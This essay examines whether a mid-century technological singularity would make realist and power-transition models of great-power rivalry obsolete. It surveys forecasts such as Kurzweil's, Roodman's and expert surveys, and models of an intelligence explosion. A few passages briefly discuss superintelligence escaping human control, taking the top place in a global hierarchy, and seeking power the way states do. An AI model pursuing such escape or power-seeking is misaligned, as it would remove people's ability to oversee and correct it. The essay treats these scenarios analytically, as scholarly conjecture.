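# Would a technological singularity around mid-century make models of great-power competition obsolete?

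## The claim, and the models of competition it would replace

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical change so fast and so deep that earlier models of human affairs fail. People who expect one mostly expect it in this century, and many put it near the middle. Some of them, the historian Ian Morris included, draw a conclusion about world politics: once machine intelligence has changed the world that thoroughly, it will no longer mean anything to ask which state or region leads it. The theories that scholars use to explain rivalry between great powers would then have nothing left to explain. (A great power is a state strong enough to contend with any other state and to shape the order among them.)

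Other writers see such machines as one more thing for states to fight over. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take seriously the possibility of a very rapid rise to superintelligence, an intelligence far more capable than humans in nearly every field. They still analyse it using familiar concepts of great-power competition, such as arms races, fear of a rising rival, and war launched before an enemy grows too strong. Of the dangers they describe, they regard only the possible loss of human control over the machines as new.

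Part of this disagreement is about facts that nobody knows yet, but much of it arises because people use the words "singularity" and "obsolete" in several senses, often without noticing.

### What people mean by a singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity exceeds every finite limit. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the example of 1/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of relativity yield only infinities. According to the Kurzweil Library's *What is the Singularity?* (2001), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had this failure of existing models in mind when he applied the word to technology in 1982. John von Neumann had used it earlier, in a remark from the 1950s quoted in Vinge's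 *Technological Singularity* (1993), when he spoke of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thinks von Neumann meant ordinary progress, only faster, whereas Vinge considers the arrival of superhuman minds essential to the idea.

In a short essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, divides uses of the term "singularity" into three schools, which he calls accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the event horizon.

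Kurzweil's version of the singularity rests on accelerating change. Technology speeds up its own development because each generation of tools is used to make the next, and Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. By that estimate, the whole twentieth century achieved about as much as twenty years at the pace of the year 2000, while the twenty-first will achieve something like twenty thousand such years. His Singularity is the future period when change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He maintains that growth rates will stay finite throughout, and that history will seem to rupture only to people who have not enhanced their own minds. He promises relief from age-old human problems but warns that people will also be better able to act on their destructive inclinations, so he does not expect the change to bring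 peace by itself.

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In the passage that Vinge quotes, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design one better than itself, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

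The argument doesn't show that each machine would improve on the last by enough to sustain the process. Yudkowsky's comparison to a nuclear chain reaction makes this condition precise. Suppose each improvement leads on average to r further improvements of about the same size. One initial improvement then yields a total of 1 + r + r² + … improvements. If r is 0.5, the total is 2, and if r is 0.9, it is 10, after which progress stops. If r is above 1, the sum grows without bound, and growth continues until it reaches a physical limit. Nobody knows the value of r, and it could fall as the easy improvements run out.

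Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or expands chip production. The software loop would probably start first and run fastest, because it requires only training new models, while the production loop requires building new factories. This difference matters a lot for rivalry between states. A software explosion might run its course inside one company's data centres before other countries knew of it, whereas one that required new factories would give them time to respond and construction they could observe.

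The event horizon is Vinge's own sense. He describes the singularity as the point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", since nobody can work out beforehand what a much cleverer mind will do. (In 1993 he wrote that a date before 2005 or after 2030 would surprise him.)

These ideas support one another in their moderate forms, but Yudkowsky points out that their strong forms contradict one another. Anyone who describes 2099 by extending smooth curves past the arrival of superhuman AI assumes that the future is predictable and that progress will not jump to a quite different speed. If nothing about the world after superintelligence is predictable, then the end of rivalry between states is not predictable either, and a writer who forecasts it has to rely on one of the other two senses.

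### How scholars explain rivalry between great powers

The oldest tradition is realism. According to a Pearson textbook, realists treat a state as a single rational actor whose top concern is security. They start from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them.

Kenneth Waltz's version of the theory makes the fewest assumptions. It assumes only that states exist under anarchy and want to survive, so it doesn't depend on wicked rulers. Each state has to look after itself because, as Waltz argues in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), it cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy. When one state threatens to dominate, the others therefore arm or ally against it. This tendency is the balance of power, which Little, in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*, calls a central concept in the theory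 and practice of international relations for five hundred years. John Mearsheimer drew a harsher conclusion from similar premises in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that because no state can know another's intentions, the safe course is to gather as much power as possible and, ideally, to dominate one's region.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Waltz* liken this way of theorising to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which draws large conclusions from a few plain premises: people want to preserve themselves, are unsure of one another's motives, depend on what others do for their safety, and are roughly equal in natural capacities. By equality, Hobbes meant that even the weakest person can find a way to kill the strongest, so nobody is safe without a common ruler. Without that premise, his war of all against all does not follow, and the strongest may rule. The balance of power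 depends on a similar premise, that the weaker states together can stop the strong one.

A. F. K. Organski, in *World Politics* (1958), thought that equality between rivals was dangerous, whereas many balance-of-power writers thought it kept the peace. He pictured world order as a pyramid with one dominant state at the top, and argued that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger, strengthened by industrialisation, catches up with the leader. Scholars call this power transition theory. Robert Gilpin described a similar but longer process in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). A leading state sets the rules, the cost of upholding them rises while rivals learn its methods and catch up, and eventually a great war decides which state sets the rules next. Rendall and colleagues trace the view that uneven growth causes war back to Thucydides.

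War destroys things that both sides value, so there ought to be some settlement that each prefers to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon asked why states fail to reach one. Sometimes each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. Sometimes they face a commitment problem, in which both prefer a bargain to war but one will later have the power and the motive to break it. A rising state may sincerely promise its neighbour that it will not exploit its greater strength in ten years' time, but nobody can hold it to that promise. The neighbour may therefore start a preventive war, fighting now while it can still win.

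### What a singularity would have to remove

These theories disagree on points as basic as whether equality between great powers is safe, but they depend on much the same conditions. A singularity could in principle remove any of those conditions.

| Condition | Which models need it | How a singularity might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Several rivals of comparable strength | Balance of power above all. Power transition theory needs at least a challenger who can catch up. | One state, company or machine pulls so far ahead that the rest cannot resist it even together. |
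| Power that shifts over years or decades | Power transition theory and Gilpin's cycles. Balancing needs it too, since alliances and armaments take time. | An intelligence explosion squeezes the shift into months or weeks, too quick for rivals to measure or answer. |
| Scarce prizes | Most models, though Waltz's can run on fear alone. | Machines produce so much, so cheaply, that land, labour and raw materials no longer repay conquest. |
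| States run by humans | All of them take it for granted. Few need it for the logic to work. | Machines, or humans with altered minds, take the decisions and perhaps want other things. |
| No enforcer above the states | All of them, and Fearon's commitment problem most directly. | One agency gains the power to police everyone, or machines let rivals bind themselves to their promises. |

Several of these routes already appear in the academic literature. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, that AI might let countries make binding commitments, and that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy. They add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself take the top place in that hierarchy. All of this is conjecture about a technology that does not exist, and they note that its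 effects are hard to predict.

Losing the five conditions in the table would not damage the old models equally. For example, if power could move from one state to another in a few months, a forecast based on decades of industrial growth would be worthless, but the reasons for conflict would get stronger. A promise that a rival made in spring might not bind it by autumn, so the commitment problem would be more severe than when the danger lay ten years off, and the rivalry could get worse.

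Models of great-power competition depend less on human rule than they seem to. Waltz's argument needs actors that want to survive and cannot trust one another, and it would apply equally well if those actors were machines. Rendall and colleagues note that the reasons analysts give for expecting advanced AI to seek power are much like those Waltz's school gives for expecting states to do so.

Realists have never agreed on how much scarce prizes matter. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz reports that his predecessor Hans Morgenthau saw two roots of conflict, the desire for scarce goods and the desire for power itself, and leaned towards the second. Abundance might satisfy the desire for goods, but it is much less clear how it could satisfy two parties who each want power over the other.

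The two remaining conditions, comparable strength among the great powers and anarchy, the absence of an enforcer above them, make up the structure of the system itself, so losing them would threaten the old models more fundamentally. In 2000, when critics were calling realism obsolete because of democracy, trade and international institutions, Waltz replied that only changes *of* the system, not changes *in* it, would make the old thinking irrelevant. He thought nuclear weapons were perhaps the greatest change in the system in history, because they decisively altered how some states provide for their security, but each state still had to provide for its own. He considered a fall in the number of great powers to two or one significant, but did not think it transformed the system. By this standard, a singularity that gave every government astonishing new weapons would not make realism obsolete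 unless it also ended anarchy.

The standard favors Waltz. His theory survives great upheavals partly because it leaves so much unpredicted, including who will win, when, and with what. Knowing that anarchy will persist in 2060 is not very useful to a planner. *National Power After AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts with what planners need to prepare for. It argues that AI will probably change both how nations create power and why they use it against each other, so strategists may be preparing for a game whose field, players, ball and rules are all changing. Its precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which took decades and was revolutionary because of the size of the change it eventually brought. Waltz could accept nearly all of this, since the system could stay the same in his sense even if the old plans became useless.

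### Three readings of "obsolete"

The two answers are compatible because they are answers to different questions. The claim that a singularity will make models of great-power competition obsolete combines at least three separate questions.

The claim may mean that competition between groups ends, either because some agency comes to rule everyone or because the rivals lose any reason to oppose one another. Theories of rivalry would then have no subject. This is the strongest reading of the claim, and the one people usually take from it.

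The claim may mean that competition continues under the same logic, but between other parties or for other prizes. Companies, machines or populations of altered humans might compete for computing power and energy, each arming because it cannot trust the rest. "Great power", meaning a powerful state, would then be a historical term, but the concepts of the balance of power and the commitment problem would still apply.

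The claim may instead mean that great-power competition continues but the models no longer predict it. The rivals might be the same states as before, but observers could no longer tell who was ahead, which assets mattered, or what would start a war.

Evidence for this last reading is easy to mistake for evidence that competition ends. An official in 1750 who ranked states by population and harvests, a sensible method in an agrarian world, would have put China far ahead of Britain. When the two went to war in 1839, China had roughly fifteen times as many people, but Britain won with the help of steamships and an industrial economy. The official's model had failed badly, but it was a war between two powers that exposed the failure, and China lost territory and silver as a result. It would have been unreasonable to conclude that states had stopped competing.

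Therefore, even a successful argument that superintelligence will defeat our forecasts does not show that rivalry itself will stop. To show that, one has to name the condition for rivalry that would disappear and explain what would remove it and why nothing would take its place.

None of the three readings settles what happens before the singularity. Vinge held that progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation offers such an economic and military advantage that a state which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. His explanation of why the singularity could not be stopped is a realist argument from anarchy, and so relies on one of the old models that he said must go.

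## Why the singularity is placed around mid-century

Forecasters using different kinds of evidence arrive at dates close to 2045. Ray Kurzweil based his forecast on the price of computing. David Roodman ran a growth model on twelve thousand years of world output and got 2047. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at nearly every task by 2047. These dates are for different events, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Kurzweil's is the year when computing reaches a certain quantity, and Roodman's is the year when output in his model becomes infinite. The researchers were estimating when human-level AI would arrive, which might happen decades before a singularity or never lead to one.

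### From the price of computing to 2045

In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) dates the singularity to 2045 and says that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. His calculation is easiest to follow in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts.

Kurzweil estimates that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would do the work of one human brain, so 10²⁶ would do the work of ten billion. By the early 2030s, he expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so the hardware made in a single year would perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as the whole human race. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second,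 so a year's production would perform 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.

Kurzweil waits until machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence by a factor of a billion because he thinks equality, in the early 2030s, would not expand our intelligence profoundly enough to count as a singularity. AI Impacts finds this unclear, and it is hard to see why the threshold should be a billion rather than a thousand or a million, either of which would make the date years earlier.

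The pace is also a problem, because the date of 2045 depends on the doubling time getting shorter. The computing that $1,000 buys has to double thirty times in about fifteen years, or twice a year, to go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶. But Kurzweil's own figure in 2005 was one doubling a year, and at that rate thirty doublings would end in the 2060s. AI Impacts also gives a more generous estimate for the early 2030s, which leaves only twenty doublings.

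So far it hasn't. Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling about every sixteen months over some eighteen years. Doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 260,000. In 2005 Kurzweil also expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020. He told Science Friday that the latest machine on his graph performs 135 billion per second for each dollar, so $1,000 still buys only about one-seventieth of what he expected.

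Despite all this, the sequel keeps the date at "around 2045", though a reviewer in Nautilus reads it as some time in the 2040s. The book puts more emphasis on people merging with the machines, predicting that they will connect their brains to virtual neurons in the cloud and multiply their own computing power by millions.

He also seems to have lowered his estimate of the computing power a human mind requires. In the Science Friday interview he put it at about a trillion calculations per second, a ten-thousandth of the 2005 figure. If he meant that number, eight dollars' worth of the latest hardware would already be enough, and whatever machines still lack must be something other than hardware.

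Kurzweil knew that software mattered, and in 2005 he expected it to come from reverse-engineering the brain, with effective models of every region by the mid-2020s. Nobody has such models, but AI improved enormously anyway because engineers trained large neural networks on text and other data. His forecast of human-level machines by 2029 therefore looks better today than the reason he gave for it. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, which also relied on steady hardware improvement, ends in four years.

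### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Kurzweil's curves climb very fast but never reach infinity. Hyperbolic growth does. If Y is the size of the world economy, its simplest form is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

where a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. When b is zero the growth rate stays the same whatever the size of the economy, and the result is ordinary exponential growth. When b is above zero, a bigger economy grows at a higher rate. Starting from size Y₀, the solution is then

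Y(t) = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at time 1/(b × g), where g is the initial growth rate. At that point Y is infinite. If b is 1, an economy that starts out growing at 3% a year gets there in 33 years. The first doubling takes nearly 17 years, the second a little over 8, and the third about 4, with infinitely many more in the time that remains. If b is 0.5, the same economy takes 67 years to reach that point.

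In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) recalls the most notorious use of this kind of curve. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to world population since the birth of Jesus and projected that population would become infinite in 2026. They gave the day, evidently in jest, as Friday, 13 November, which is five weeks away as of early October 2026. Population growth actually peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half when Roodman wrote.

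Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes the episode as a warning that many things grow at an accelerating rate for a while and then level off, as demographers now expect world population to do at around 11 billion. Roodman agrees that the failed forecast should make forecasters humble, but he doesn't think it settles the question, because the acceleration before 1960 was real and had a cause. More people have more ideas, and an idea about growing wheat, unlike a plough, can be used by everybody at once. It therefore helps feed more people, who have more ideas in turn.

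His example shows how quickly this compounds. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input grows by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36.

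Around the time of von Foerster's forecast, one link in this chain was breaking, because people who grew richer began to have fewer children. Economists call this the demographic transition. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses it to explain why income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though world output accelerated over the past ten thousand years. AI systems that could do research might restore the link, since a richer world can build more of them even if people don't want more children.

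Roodman fitted his model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. (Ian Morris does something comparable with an index of social development.) The series runs from 10,000 BCE, when Roodman estimates that four million people each produced about $400 a year, to 2019. He added random shocks to the equation to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, then calculated when output in the model would become infinite. The median year is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063, and the chance in the model that output never becomes infinite is one in 10⁶⁹.

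That last number deserves suspicion because it holds only if the equation is right, and Roodman notes that his margins of error leave out uncertainty about the equation's form. Starting the same model from 10,000 BCE instead of 2019 gives a median explosion date of 1527. When he fitted the model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in nine-tenths of the simulated histories. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

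Roodman doesn't expect the economy to become infinite, since the time new techniques take to spread is enough to rule that out. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could shoot up or fall. He models only total output, which leaves open who would own it, though the gap between two economies of different sizes would keep widening if each followed his equation.

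In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described the same history as a series of jumps between steady growth rates. The world economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years after industrialization. Growth in each period was on the order of a hundred times faster than in the one before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double in weeks, and Hanson saw the pattern as weak evidence that one might come within a century.

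Hanson's curve never reaches infinity, and it yields no particular year. It would also give less warning, because growth can stay at 3% until the jump begins, whereas on a hyperbola growth climbs visibly for decades before reaching infinity. Roodman's tests lend Hanson some support, since a single smooth curve should have fit the nineteenth century and Roodman's did not quite fit it.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

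The mid-century date also comes from surveys. The 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite polled 2,778 AI experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives newer figures. Its demanding definition of human-level AI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction.

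Both years assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Their answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only after that.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has an earlier forecast based on a different definition. Its "first general AI system" must pass a range of cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, in which judges try to identify it as a machine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reported that the users' forecast was mid-2030 in February 2025. By July 2026 the forecast had moved about two years later, to October 2032, even though AI systems had been improving fast. Some of the gap between Metaculus and the Institute must come from their definitions, since a machine could get through the two-hour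 conversation and still be worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer.

Human-level AI would not by itself be a singularity, because a machine that does research as well as a person adds only one researcher to the world's supply. A singularity would also require running enormous numbers of these machines or having them improve their successors quickly, and laboratories and factories would have to put their discoveries to use.

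MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI contributes as much thinking as humanity does, total research effort will grow at something closer to AI's rate, and a century's worth of technical progress could fit into less than ten years. They estimate that the world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year. The computation used to train the leading AI models has grown about 4.5 times a year. Better algorithms make each unit of computation go about three times further every year, and improvements after training add another factor of three, according to an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. Together these come to more than thirtyfold growth a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to move fastest, and fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to lag.

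Experts are divided about this step. Just over half of respondents to the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at most tasks.

### Whether the feedback would be strong enough

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate through many rounds of self-improvement. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. In one model by Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in under eighteen months, and becomes infinite at exactly eighteen months.

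Thorstad's most substantial objection is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Engineers kept doubling the capacity of computer chips about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much at the end as at the beginning. Thorstad adds that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problems themselves.

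Growth models can include this difficulty and still explode. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a version that economists use:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. How fast ideas get harder to find is measured by β, while λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If L stays constant, any β above zero makes progress slower than exponential.

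But suppose AI does the research. More efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers, so labour equals the stock of computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, this is the hyperbolic equation again, with b now equal to λ − β. In the model, efficiency still explodes as long as λ is larger than β, even if ideas keep getting harder to find forever.

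Thorstad's figures show that β is above zero, which few people deny. They don't show that β is larger than λ, and his example of computer chips suggests that it is smaller. Chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, growing about three-million-fold, while research effort rose eighteenfold. If the chips themselves had done the research, and their effort had grown in step with their capacity, it would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work.

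That sum includes only research effort, but chips also need mines, power stations and factories that cost billions. Thorstad borrows a point about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If a process has ten equal parts and machines make nine of them instantaneous, the whole process runs only ten times faster, because the tenth part takes as long as before. Even if I. J. Good's machine could design a better machine instantly, the new machine would still take time to build.

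In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for bottlenecks of this sort across the whole economy. His answer depends on whether cheap computing can replace other goods and services. If it can, people spend a growing share of their money on computing as its price falls, and the economy eventually grows as fast as computing does. Otherwise, computing becomes a trivial expense, and slow-growing sectors such as haircuts and housing limit overall growth.

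If a singularity were approaching, productivity growth should be speeding up and income should be shifting from workers to the owners of capital. Nordhaus looked for these signs in economic statistics. Capital's share of income had been rising slowly, but productivity growth was not speeding up, and he concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI systems, and his method is better at showing that an acceleration has not begun than at ruling out a later one.

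Thorstad also argues that decades of exponential growth in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. Ord shows that the chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because players' ratings are on a logarithmic scale. When a rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially. Whether progress looks linear or explosive can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

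Ord doesn't believe in infinite growth either. His main reason, which earlier models mostly obscured, is that each round of AI improvement takes time. Someone has to design a system, train it and put it to work on the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. However large the gain in each round, a finite number of rounds gives a finite result. Growth could reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it, so the generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero.

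In an early model by Ray Solomonoff, machines twice as fast do the research for the next doubling of speed in half the time. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling must take at least, say, a week, speed never becomes infinite.

Ord thinks a floor of that kind is very likely. Some steps in building AI take seconds, but training a large model takes months and a new method of making chips can take decades. In the alternative he sketches, progress starts at the exponential pace that human researchers can manage. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds shorten and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds are as short as they can get, progress settles into a much faster exponential until it levels off at some limit. The shift from the slower exponential to the faster one looks much like one of Hanson's jumps.

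Whether the curve would reach infinity makes little difference to rivalry between states. Ord observes that if AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

### How much of the research AI does now

AI already helps to build AI, so in that sense the loop has started. Ord mentions systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices, that write code for new models and that run experiments to improve them, and he calls these minor examples of partial automation. Anthropic reports more extensive automation. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it said its Claude models had produced over 80% of the code it adopted in May. In September, using ratings made by its own models, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, although people still supervise that work.

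Outside researchers have found more modest performance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the results and rejected both.

On this evidence, no self-sustaining loop exists yet. People still choose the questions and judge the answers, and faster coding doesn't speed up either task. Two case studies are not enough to show whether these tasks will remain slow or AI will take them over in a few years.

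Even a clear acceleration would be hard to interpret. Suppose some measure of AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord shows that a curve with this pattern stays finite at every date, though many people would take it for the start of a hyperbola. In his view, measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because that depends on how the feedback behaves later. He would like AI companies to report their generation times, because a lower limit on those would at least show where the acceleration has to stop.

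### What hangs on the date

Roodman's 95% range runs from 2031 to 2063, and the great powers could change a lot in that time. Someone looking thirty years ahead in 1986 would have expected the Soviet Union to remain the main rival of the United States, but the Soviet Union broke up five years later.

If a singularity came in 2030, the great powers would be roughly those of today. The United States and China would lead, with the nuclear forces, chip factories and AI companies they already have or are now building. There would be no time for ordinary economic growth or new alliances to change the ranking. A modest lead in AI at that moment could matter more than any long-term strength in population or industry.

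By 2060 China's population will be smaller and much older, and India may have become a great power. The United States and China may have fought or settled their differences, or one of them may have fallen behind for reasons unrelated to AI. Scholars would also have another generation of evidence for testing power transition theory, which concerns the effects of uneven industrial growth over decades.

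Governments also act on when they expect the singularity. A government that expects superintelligence in 2030 has a reason to race for it now, and its rivals can see that. The race could cause damage this decade even if the singularity comes in 2060 or never comes.

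## The argument that old models fail because nothing beyond the singularity can be predicted

Vinge's case against the old models grew out of a problem he knew as a science fiction writer. In 1993 he reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They used to set their wildest inventions, such as galactic empires, millions of years ahead. Now even their most careful extrapolations became impossible to continue within decades, because a realistic story about that period would need characters more intelligent than its author.

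Vinge's argument has an unstated premise. We predict what people will do by picturing their options and asking which we would choose in their place, and this works only if we can think of everything they can. Vinge argues that the singularity will bring minds that think of things we cannot, and that those minds will steer events. We will therefore be unable to predict what happens next, so he concludes that "our old models must be discarded".

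Vinge bases this claim on more than speed. He calls a human-level mind running a million times faster than ours weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, which he illustrates by asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), the notes for a talk, he compared our chances of imagining events after the singularity to a flatworm's chances of imagining opera.

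### How complete our ignorance would be

Robin Hanson replied to Vinge in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of short responses. He thinks goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and have sciences of the mind, and by pooling what they know, groups already manage systems that no single member could. Hanson sees little reason to think that nobody could explain a superior mind to us. He expects the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which we can suddenly predict nothing.

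That is a good answer to the claim that such minds would be incomprehensible, but a weaker one to the claim that they would be unpredictable. A chess beginner could never have predicted a grandmaster's brilliant sacrifice, but once it has been played, the grandmaster can explain it to the beginner in five minutes.

But crude predictions may not require understanding. A participant in the same debate, quoted in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, observed that creatures with very simple models of human behaviour survive, often at our expense. They model only the few things about us that matter to them.

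Another contributor to the 1998 *Comments* called unpredictability a very strong claim. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody could tell which actions would help it go well, so nobody would have a reason to try. Yet Vinge wants to try. He compares humanity to someone about to start an avalanche who can still choose the initial conditions, though he admits that the right nudge may not be clear. His advice makes sense only if we can predict something about the world after the singularity.

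If we knew nothing about what follows a singularity, we could not forecast the end of great-power competition either, or even give odds on it. If we treat "competition ends" and "competition continues" as equally likely, the chance that it ends is 50%. If we instead treat rule by one agency, rivalry among states, rivalry among companies and rivalry among machines as equally likely, the chance is 25%. Someone who knew nothing would have no grounds for preferring either list.

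### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what he means by calling Garry Kasparov a highly intelligent chess player when he cannot predict Kasparov's moves. He imagines Kasparov facing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell the two apart, so he would guess that either man will make the move that looks best to Yudkowsky. But he can still expect Kasparov to win, and that expectation about the outcome is what he means by calling Kasparov highly intelligent.

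Chess ratings put numbers on beliefs of this kind. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score, per game,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, a lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can calculate these scores from the ratings.

Ratings come from past games, though, and no superintelligence has a record of contests with its equals. The forecast also depends on knowing what the player wants. A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that we must know Kasparov is trying to win, since the same skill would let him lose on purpose. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport, he cannot predict each turn, but he knows where they will end up because he knows where his friend means to go.

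Chess has fixed rules, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Whether world politics would keep any fixed rules after a singularity is harder to say and depends on the type of model used.

### Models of agents and models of situations

In 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington a long telegram that attributed Soviet conduct to Russian history and Marxist belief. His forecasts depended on how one set of leaders thought. Nobody could make such forecasts about a mind that works in ways we cannot follow, so Vinge's argument is a serious objection to models that depend on how a particular agent thinks.

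Waltz's theory is a structural model. Its premises describe several agents with conflicting aims living under anarchy, but do not specify how clever those agents are.

A simple arms race shows that a model can still predict rivals' choices when their technology is unpredictable. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to build a new weapon. Each values the outcome at 4 if it alone has the weapon, 3 if neither does, 2 if both do, and 1 if only the other does. Each does better by building, whether the other side holds back (4 rather than 3) or builds (2 rather than 1). Both therefore build, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. If both rivals became a thousand times cleverer, they might design weapons that nobody today could imagine, but they would still both build them as long as they had the same choices and ranked the outcomes in the same order.

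Cleverer rivals might value the outcomes differently or find a third choice, such as a promise that each side can check. Structural models can fail in these ways, but our inability to follow the machines' thoughts doesn't show that the models will fail. Showing that requires a definite claim about the world after the singularity.

Contributors to the 1998 *Comments* disagreed about what would still hold after a singularity. Damien Broderick, who had written a book on the singularity, suggested that perhaps only game theory and the laws of physics would still guide us after the middle of the century. The contributor who objected to the claim of unpredictability thought that economic rationality would make independent, competing agents partly predictable, though he suspected there might not be several of them. Yudkowsky, then an enthusiast for the singularity, doubted that even game theory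 would survive, asking whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one agent.

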